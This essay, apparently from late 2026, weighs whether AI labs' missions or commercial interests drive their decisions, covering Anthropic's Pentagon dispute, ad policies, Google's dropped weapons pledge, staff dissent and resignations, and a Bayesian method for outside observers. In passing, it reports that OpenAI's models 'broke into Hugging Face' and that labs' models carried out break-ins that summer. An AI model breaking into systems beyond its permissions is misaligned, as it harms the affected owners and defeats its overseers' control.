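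In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models aren't reliable enough. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. By that reasoning, the weapons limit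 could end once the models improve.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides might be defining "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. If an agency legally bought location records for 50 million phones and asked Claude to build a profile of each owner, a clause allowing all lawful uses would permit this, but Anthropic's wording was meant to forbid it. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's last offer because, a spokesperson told Fortune, it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

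The Pentagon's best argument is that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, put it in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. Few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose a country's wars. But a supplier that declines to sell a product for one purpose has not taken operational control, particularly if the buyer can go elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

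#### The designation

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

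The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that this could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also supplied the military. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

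The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. That day, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California suspended the measures within weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process.

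In April, however, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against the management of military technology during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

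MeriTalk reported in April that the split barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it sell to other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. The later rulings appear to have left this unchanged.

#### What the refusal cost

Estimates of the loss vary widely, mainly because they are based on different versions of the ban. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists several from Anthropic's court declarations, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives a much larger one from unnamed insiders.

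| Estimated loss | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $200 million over two years | The July 2025 agreement alone | Court order |
| More than $150 million a year | Recurring revenue that Anthropic's head of public sector expected to lose immediately | The Standard |
| Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 | All work for the Defense Department | The Standard |
| "Multiple billions" in 2026 | All business with federal agencies and defence contractors, if the whole ban stood | Court order |
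| Tens of billions over the coming years | Direct and indirect contracts, if the blacklisting lasts | Axios |

Anthropic had a reason to emphasise large losses in court, where it had to show harm, and small ones when speaking to customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive assured customers that the designation didn't affect the "vast majority" of them. Both accounts can be true, because he was describing the narrow letter, while the court declarations described the full ban, which the California court blocked.

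The agreement was small. Spread evenly, it was worth $50 million per half-year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But some of the wider damage was real. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

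In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also described export restrictions that the Commerce Department imposed in June on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the government lifted the restrictions. The restrictions may have been unrelated to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but a company on bad terms with its government has to consider a possible connection. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

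#### Was it the mission?

Refusing also brought Anthropic customers. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the ban. If the publicity brought in a million lasting subscribers at $20 a month, they would pay $240 million a year, more than twice the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. A purely commercial lab that was good at publicity might therefore have refused the contract too.

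It probably wouldn't have risked the designation. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, and Amodei refused publicly two days later, when he could not have known that a judge would block most of the ban. No likely gain in subscribers would have covered the possible loss, which was then billions of dollars and the goodwill of investors who were also military suppliers.

The judge in the California case concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and might have made a deal with the company quietly. If so, Anthropic could perhaps have kept its two limits and lost much less by keeping its criticism private. That makes its tactics questionable, but it still chose to speak publicly after hearing the threat.

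Small Wars Journal (2026) published a broader criticism, that the company's "virtue is selective". The critic argues that Anthropic has no moral authority over the military because it sells AI as fast as it can, even though Amodei predicts that AI will cause painful unemployment. This inconsistency shows that Anthropic's mission doesn't govern everything the company does, but not that its reasons for this refusal were false. The mission still constrained one large decision, which makes Anthropic different from a lab whose mission never constrains it.

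Amodei also says in his February statement that Anthropic gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. By his account, this cost more than the Pentagon agreement was worth, but it's weaker evidence because the figure comes from Anthropic alone and the policy pleased many of the officials who decide on export controls and government contracts.

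### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, a principle Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two limits and had protected them by other means. The contract cited existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and OpenAI would keep control of its safety filters and have staff with security clearances involved. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute and had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

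Many people, including some of OpenAI's users, were not persuaded. Within days Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought data. Amodei had already called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which the California court order describes, but he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI had just taken his customer.

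OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI runs a filter that can block a request, while Anthropic had no way to enforce the limits in its contract. But the filter may block something lawful that the Pentagon wants. Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, the Pentagon can then say that OpenAI must provide a working model, and OpenAI would have to change the filter or start the dispute it avoided in February.

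In April 2026, The Information reported that Google had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Google defended the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security.

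These deals help to show what a commercial lab would have done in Anthropic's place, which is usually a matter of guesswork. Three leading labs faced roughly the same demand from the same customer within a few months. OpenAI and Google accepted it, while Anthropic refused and gave up a deal that its closest competitors thought worth having. OpenAI and Google may sincerely believe that a democratic government should have the best AI and that they can do more good as suppliers than as critics. But their decisions at least show that a lab could accept and still stay respectable, keep most of its customers and continue to hire.

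Anthropic's customer base also made the refusal harder. The company earns most of its money from businesses, many of which sell to the US government, so a ban on contractors threatened much more of its revenue than it would have at a company that relies on consumer subscriptions.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard in 2024 that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a "last resort". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, and keep the more expensive plans free of ads. The tests began in the United States the following month.

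OpenAI didn't break a commitment by introducing ads, because Altman had never promised to keep them out. He had also become more open to them in public during 2025. But if ads really were a last resort, introducing them suggests that OpenAI's other ways of paying for compute were no longer enough.

OpenAI's main reason for advertising was access. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and Altman argued that many of them want to use a lot of AI for free. This fits a mission to benefit all of humanity better than most commercial arguments do. A student in Lagos who can't afford $20 a month may well be better off with a capable model that shows ads than with a weak one that doesn't.

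OpenAI also set limits on ads. It said it would label them and keep them apart from ChatGPT's answers, would not let them influence those answers, would not sell conversations to advertisers, and would not show ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. It also said that it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, which is close to the rule that would exclude an endless feed of AI-made videos. That promise will become harder to keep. Suppose ads earn a cent for every ten minutes of use and 500 million people see them. An extra ten minutes a day from each person would be worth $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. The staff who design ChatGPT would know this, even if they were told to ignore it.

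On 4 February 2026, a few days before OpenAI's tests began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placement. It argued that people tell Claude about private and difficult matters, and that an assistant that earns money from advertisers has a reason to steer conversations towards a sale. It added that even ads kept separate from the answers would tempt a company to maximise use. These are good arguments, and they apply to any lab's assistant.

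Anthropic gives up little revenue by promising not to run ads. It has far fewer free users than OpenAI and gets most of its revenue from businesses, which would object to ads in a tool their employees use for confidential work. If advertising earned $5 per free user per year (an invented figure), a lab with 800 million free users would give up $4 billion a year by refusing ads, and a lab with 20 million would give up $100 million. Anthropic then used the promise in Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in AI. Altman called the commercials dishonest, because OpenAI had ruled out the kind of ads they showed, and said that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people.

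He was right that the promise not to show ads suits Anthropic's business. A purely commercial lab with the same customers would probably have made it too, so it is weak evidence that the mission governs the company's decisions. The evidence would be stronger if Claude gained several hundred million free users and Anthropic still refused to show them ads. Anthropic has left itself room to change the policy, since it said only that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit it.

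Hassabis said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but Google can afford to wait a long time because its search engine already earns so much from advertising.

### Google's pledge on weapons

A company can also hold to a refusal for years and then drop it. In 2018, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

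The pledge seems to have had some effect. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, saying it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some required government certifications, so it might have lost anyway. If it had a one-in-ten chance of winning, it gave up about $1 billion in expected revenue.

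On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They argued that companies and governments that share those values should work together, including on national security. Google replaced the list with promises to maintain human oversight, pay attention to international law and human rights, and pursue projects whose benefits it judged to substantially outweigh their risks.

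A person could reasonably have changed their mind about military AI between 2018 and 2025, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and AI had become much more useful to armies. Amodei holds a similar view about democracies, and Anthropic sold to the military well before the dispute. But the argument that democracies need to lead supports an exception for democratic governments' defence, which Google could have written. It doesn't explain why Google also removed its limit on surveillance that violates accepted norms.

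The commercial reasons fit the timing better. Military demand for AI was growing quickly, Google's rivals were already selling to the Pentagon, and seven years had passed since the protests. Keeping the pledge would have cost far more in 2025 than in 2018. About fourteen months after dropping it, Google had its classified agreement. Nobody outside management had to approve dropping the pledge, because Google has no trustee or foundation with that power.

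### OpenAI's postponed listing

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). The reasoning is plausible, since public shareholders watch quarterly growth and a listing takes up months of executives' attention. OpenAI had paused training in August after its models broke into Hugging Face, so its executives had better uses for that time.

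OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to wait. Investors were already disappointed by its growth, and they could have used a prospectus to study its losses and compare it with Anthropic, which was preparing its own huge share sale. The company would have had to list the break-in among the risks. It also had enough cash in reserve to delay. A purely commercial company in this position might easily have chosen 2027 too.

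OpenAI gave up no revenue by postponing. It only delayed raising money, which will have been costly if investors offer worse terms next year. OpenAI's actions in 2027 will help show which reason mattered more. If it lists as soon as growth recovers, without having met any safety condition it named beforehand, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If growth recovers and it still waits for a safety problem to be solved, Altman will deserve more credit than he does now.

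### The refusals compared

The Pentagon dispute is the strongest of these cases, because the threatened loss was large and Anthropic knew about it in advance and has kept the limit in place. Cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party may also have been expensive, but the only estimate of the loss is Anthropic's own. The other refusals either cost little or have ended.

| Case | Amount at stake | Commercial gain from refusing | Does the limit still hold? |
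|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses two military uses | Up to $200 million from the agreement, and billions in 2026 if the full ban had stood | Publicity and new users, probably worth less than the threatened loss | Yes, with a request for a rehearing pending in late November |
| Anthropic cuts off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Goodwill in Washington | Yes, when Amodei described it in February 2026 |
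| Anthropic keeps ads out of Claude | Probably small with its present customers | A selling point, and the trust of business customers | Apparently, though Anthropic may revisit it |
| OpenAI holds back from ads in ChatGPT | Potentially billions of dollars a year | A simpler product while it was gaining users | No, tests began in February 2026 |
| Google pledges not to build AI for weapons | A chance at a contract worth up to $10 billion | Calmer staff after the Maven protests | No, Google removed it in February 2025 |
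| OpenAI postpones its listing | No revenue, only a delay in raising capital | Time to improve its growth before investors examine it | For 2026 only, with a listing planned for 2027 |

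## Hiring for the mission and handling dissent

Charters, trustees and safety frameworks leave most of a lab's daily decisions to ordinary employees. Suppose an engineer is testing whether a new model refuses dangerous requests. Her lab requires a refusal rate of 95% and the model reaches 96%, but she suspects the test questions were too easy. No policy obliges her to mention it, and the launch is on Thursday. Whether she tells her managers depends on what she cares about and on how the lab treated the last person who delayed a launch.

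Growth and share ownership both make an employee who disagrees more likely to keep quiet. A lab that doubles its staff within a year can't choose newcomers as carefully as it chose its first fifty people, and many of them learn the job from colleagues who arrived a few months earlier. Shares give almost everyone a personal reason to want products to launch on time. Anthropic's stock market listing made hundreds of people millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026).

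### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic tries to select for the mission by giving every candidate, whatever the job, a culture interview. Meyer writes that interviewers must have worked at the company for at least 30 days and completed several stages of training. According to 虎嗅网's *万亿美元AI公司，面试时禁止使用AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, they can come from any department and can reject someone who passed every technical round. The article adds that candidates do well if they challenge the company with good arguments. If the interview rewarded only agreement, the lab would end up hiring people who never object.

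Interviewers ask candidates whether they would accept losing the value of their stock if Anthropic held back models it couldn't guarantee were safe, in the wording Meyer takes from TIME. An applicant quoted by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, remembered a harsher version, in which Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered only a general question about safety and revenue, perhaps because interviewers don't follow a fixed script. Two former employees said interviewers didn't ask the question in the past, though posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, suggest that some candidates got it in 2025. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons.

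A candidate gives up nothing by saying yes, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. Suppose 40 out of 100 candidates would really accept the loss, and 38 of them say so convincingly. Without coaching, 15 of the other 60 also say yes convincingly, so 38 of the 53 who pass, or 72%, mean it. If coaching raises the 15 to 45, then 38 of the 83 who pass, or 46%, mean it, compared with 40% if the lab chose candidates at random.

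The question can also lead interviewers to reject honest people. One Blind user reported telling the interviewer that they would not be happy with a stock price of zero and wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", according to the user. Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. This is probably a better test, because it is harder to invent a past decision and defend it under follow-up questions.

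Even so, the interview question about money is useful as a warning. Employees who heard then that their shares might become worthless have less reason to feel cheated when a model ships late. But their answers can't show how they will behave four years later, when the shares are worth a lot of money.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) reconstructs from memory a conversation in which an Anthropic recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. Someone who keeps such a pledge gains only a third as much personally when the share price rises, but may still want it to rise so that they can give more away.

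A commercially minded lab might well copy the interview. Meyer reports that 80% of Anthropic's staff stay and that nearly 95% of candidates for some roles accept their offers. Those rates save a lot of money when rivals are constantly bidding for the same people.

### What a delay costs one employee

Suppose an employee holds $5 million in her lab's shares and is thinking of backing a delay on safety grounds. She expects the delay to cut the share price permanently by 20%, which would cost her $1 million. But her support only makes the delay somewhat more likely, so her expected loss from giving it is $1 million multiplied by the increase in the delay's probability.

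| Her position | How much her support raises the chance of a delay | Expected loss on her shares |
|---|---|---|
| One of many engineers signing a letter | 1 percentage point | $10,000 |
| Head of the team that tested the model | 20 percentage points | $200,000 |
| Holder of the deciding vote | 100 percentage points | $1 million |

The engineer's expected loss is only 0.2% of her holding. Now suppose that $2 million of her shares are unvested, so she would forfeit them if she left, and that signing the letter carries a 5% chance of losing her job. Her expected loss from that risk is 0.05 × $2 million = $100,000, ten times as much as from the effect on the share price. On these assumptions, a lab that wants frank advice from its engineers should worry more about whether they think they can object safely than about their feelings towards the stock, though the share price matters far more for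 the person with the deciding vote.

An employee deciding whether to dissent also has to consider her colleagues, whom she sees every day. If a thousand of them have as much at stake as she does, together they stand to lose $1 billion.

Her forecast could also be wrong. A 15.9% rise, like the one that followed Anthropic's November delay, would have made her $795,000. An employee who expects investors to reward caution isn't making a financial sacrifice by supporting it.

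### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that both cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

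Coxon's job was to make models more capable. He had worked at OpenAI since 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to 虎嗅网's summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. He spent only four months at Anthropic, so he is a better witness to the race between the two companies than to Anthropic's culture.

People who knew that culture better backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but it was new for important staff who were staying to endorse the warning in public, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

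Neither company commented at first. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Within a week, the leaders of several frontier labs had called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these calls as adding to the public attention. The timing suggests that Coxon's posts may have led them to speak sooner, but they had other reasons to speak, including break-ins by their own models that summer.

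David Robinson made his resignation from OpenAI public on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, so it is bound to fail from time to time, and that the failures grow as the models do. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI, sprinting between launches, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

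OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That decision counts against the claim that OpenAI always puts the launch first. It doesn't answer Robinson's main point, though, because a lab that relies on catching problems at the last test will eventually miss one.

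### Pressure from inside

Other researchers pressed their companies without leaving. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". Several changes at OpenAI followed open criticism from its staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had attacked for supporting the AI industry. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill for independent audits.

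Employees say they helped bring about OpenAI's turn towards regulation. OpenAI says it values internal debate but ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the labs told Curi that executives now see some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. All three explanations could be partly true. Brockman's decision to drop his donation is the clearest evidence for the employees' account, since they had criticised the group it was meant for, but dropping it saved him $25 million and cost OpenAI no revenue.

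Staff have this influence because the best researchers are so scarce that labs have offered a few of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety and regulation seriously to keep such people. At Anthropic, researchers also made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Leaders who refuse a contract because their researchers would quit are making a commercial calculation, but the mission has still changed the decision through the people the lab hired. This effect lasts only as long as the lab needs those people, and threats to resign will worry executives less as AI does more of the research.

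Staff can oppose the board responsible for upholding the mission, as they did in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft after the board fired him.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. All three were safety researchers, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which found no reported link to Robinson's departure. A lab has to punish leaks that could help someone steal a model. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that safety researchers who make trouble lose their jobs.

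### Leave or stay?

Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter on 8 October urging researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people expect the race to go on and try to make their own piece of it safer. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders. He also has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire them.

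The usual argument against resigning in protest is that the lab will replace those who leave with people who object less. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, describes former colleagues who feel caught between that outcome and taking part in "enormous harm" themselves (*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026). Suppose a lab's managers will delay a release if at least eight of its twenty senior safety researchers object, and ten are prepared to. If three of those ten resign and their replacements stay quiet, only seven objectors remain and the model ships.

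This argument assumes that managers listen to the ten. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports both sides. OpenAI disbanded the team after its leaders left, but had already been refusing it chips while they were there. The New York Magazine interviews also include complaints that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Researchers have a good reason to stay if their objections have changed a launch, but if they have objected for two years without effect, their presence mostly helps the lab's reputation.

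Where people go also matters. Benton joined the evaluator METR because he thinks politicians won't restrain the labs while the public can't see what happens inside them. OpenAI has since named METR as one of its embedded assessors, so someone who leaves one lab for METR may gain access to another. Joe Carlsmith moved into a lab instead. He left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explains in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He then co-wrote Claude's constitution, which he could hardly have done from outside.

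I think Bengio's advice is right for some of these people but too broad as a general rule. If everyone who put safety first followed it, nobody would be left to notice that the test questions were too easy.

### Anthropic after 5,000 staff

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees around the time of its dispute with the Pentagon, by Meyer's account, and more than 5,000 by late November. At least half of its staff had therefore joined within the previous nine months. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A company can't double in size that quickly by recruiting only from those groups.

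Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five people are a small sample for such a large company, and former employees may be more critical than those who stay. But one of the strongest complaints came before most of the growth, when the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team resigned in early 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

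Anthropic replied to Nolan that it has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying at the listing that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on culture. He gives regular talks to the whole company. These can reach 5,000 people as easily as 500, but an employee with a doubt about a particular test still has to take it to a manager, who may also be new.

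Anthropic's norm of speaking openly seems to have survived. Hubinger said publicly that the company had no plan, and few large companies would tolerate that two months before selling shares. It is less clear whether speaking openly still changes what Anthropic does. Mowshowitz calls its safety culture "relatively strong" but inadequate, which fits this evidence.

### What protects people who object

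OpenAI and Anthropic have both used exit agreements that restricted criticism by former staff. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Anthropic then used its Responsible Scaling Policy to rule out agreements that would stop staff from raising such concerns publicly.

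The problem may not be over. 虎嗅网 still warned in an October 2026 summary that companies may let departing employees keep vested shares only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement. Confidentiality agreements also remain, and Vendrov chose which memories to publish partly to respect the ones he had signed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier labs from punishing some staff for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported and inform their directors every quarter.

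The act has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a capability researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. The act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do over $1 billion of damage. It protects reports to officials and managers, but not posts on X or essays in The Atlantic. By contrast, the European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act.

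Since Anthropic became a listed company, US law has also forbidden it to retaliate against employees who report securities fraud. An employee who believes Anthropic has misled investors about a model's safety can therefore report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission with that protection.

All of this does little for the engineer with the easy test questions. She has doubts but no evidence yet of fraud or of a danger to fifty people, and by the time she has it, the model may have been on sale for months.

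## Judging from outside whether the mission governs

Outsiders know even less than the lab's own engineers. They see launches, contracts, new policies and resignations, usually alongside the lab's explanation, and they often judge a decision after learning how it turned out. They then remember the broken promises or refusals that fit their existing opinion of the lab. An observer can reduce this bias by choosing which decisions will count as evidence before the lab makes them.

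### Keeping a log of decisions

Anyone can keep such a log, in four steps:

1. List the decisions a lab is due to make in the coming year, such as model launches, large contracts, changes to its safety framework or a stock market listing.
2. For each decision, write down what a purely commercial lab would do. Mark the decisions where the mission seems to require something else. Ideally, a critic and a defender of the lab do this separately and keep only the decisions they both marked.
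3. When the lab decides, record who made the decision, what reason they gave at the time, and what the lab gave up after subtracting anything it gained.
4. Check a year later whether the decision still stands.

For three decisions that were open in early December 2026, the log might begin like this:

| Decision | What a purely commercial lab would do | What would count as evidence for the mission |
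|---|---|---|
| Whether Anthropic starts pretraining its next model in January | Start as soon as the model's weights are secure | Waiting longer because the alignment work is unfinished |
| When OpenAI lists its shares | List once growth recovers | Waiting to meet a safety condition it named in advance |
| What powers the OpenAI Foundation keeps after a listing | Ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if investors object | Keeping the terms and accepting a lower share price |

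The guesses in the middle column may be wrong, but an observer who has written them down can't quietly change them later to suit the outcome.

The third step is to find out who decided, because a chief executive's refusal is mainly evidence of what that person wants. If a board or safety committee overrules the chief executive, the mission has a better chance of surviving a change of leader.

### How far one decision should change a belief

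Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's mission governs it and a 50% chance that the lab is purely commercial. A new decision should change that belief only if it was more likely under one explanation than the other. With these equal starting chances, the updated probability that the mission governs is the decision's probability under the mission explanation divided by the sum of its probabilities under both explanations.

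An observer learns almost nothing about whether the mission governs when a lab closes a product that loses money and uses scarce chips, as Sora did, however much the press writes about it. A lab governed by its mission might close such a product with a probability of 0.9, and a commercial lab with a probability of 0.8. If the observer's belief that the mission governs started at 50%, the closure would raise it to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

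Suppose a lab refuses a contract at a large expected loss. If the probability of refusing is 0.6 for a lab governed by its mission and 0.1 for a commercial one, an observer's belief that the mission governs rises from 50% to 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. The refusal is good evidence because a commercial lab is much less likely to refuse, even though a lab governed by its mission might also accept the contract.

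A year later the lab quietly accepts the same contract. Suppose a lab governed by its mission would reverse such a refusal 10% of the time, and a commercial lab that had refused would reverse it 50% of the time. The belief that the mission governs the lab falls from 86% to about 55%, close to where it began. If the refusal had survived the year, the belief would have risen to about 92%.

All these probabilities are invented, and the one for the commercial lab matters most, so two observers who disagree about a case should first argue about what a commercial lab would have done.

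#### Refusals that pay

That probability is higher when refusing is good for business. If the expected publicity raised a commercial lab's probability of refusing from 0.1 to 0.4, the same refusal would increase the belief only to 60%. Anthropic gained users from its dispute with the Pentagon, so an observer should allow for this, but only to a limited extent, because the potential loss from the threatened ban was far larger than the likely gain.

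#### Refusals the lab chose to announce

Labs also choose which decisions to publicise. Suppose a lab faces ten conflicts between mission and profit, and announces only those in which it refuses the profitable option. A lab governed by its mission that refuses 60% of the time will almost certainly have at least one refusal to announce, but a commercial lab that refuses only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of having one. An observer who learns only that the lab refused something should therefore raise their estimate that the mission governs from 50% to about 61%, not to 86%.

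Decisions with a common cause can mislead in a similar way. Treating ten closures like the first one as separate pieces of evidence would raise the belief to 76%, but if one chip shortage caused all ten, together they provide little more evidence than a single closure.

#### Decisions nobody outside sees

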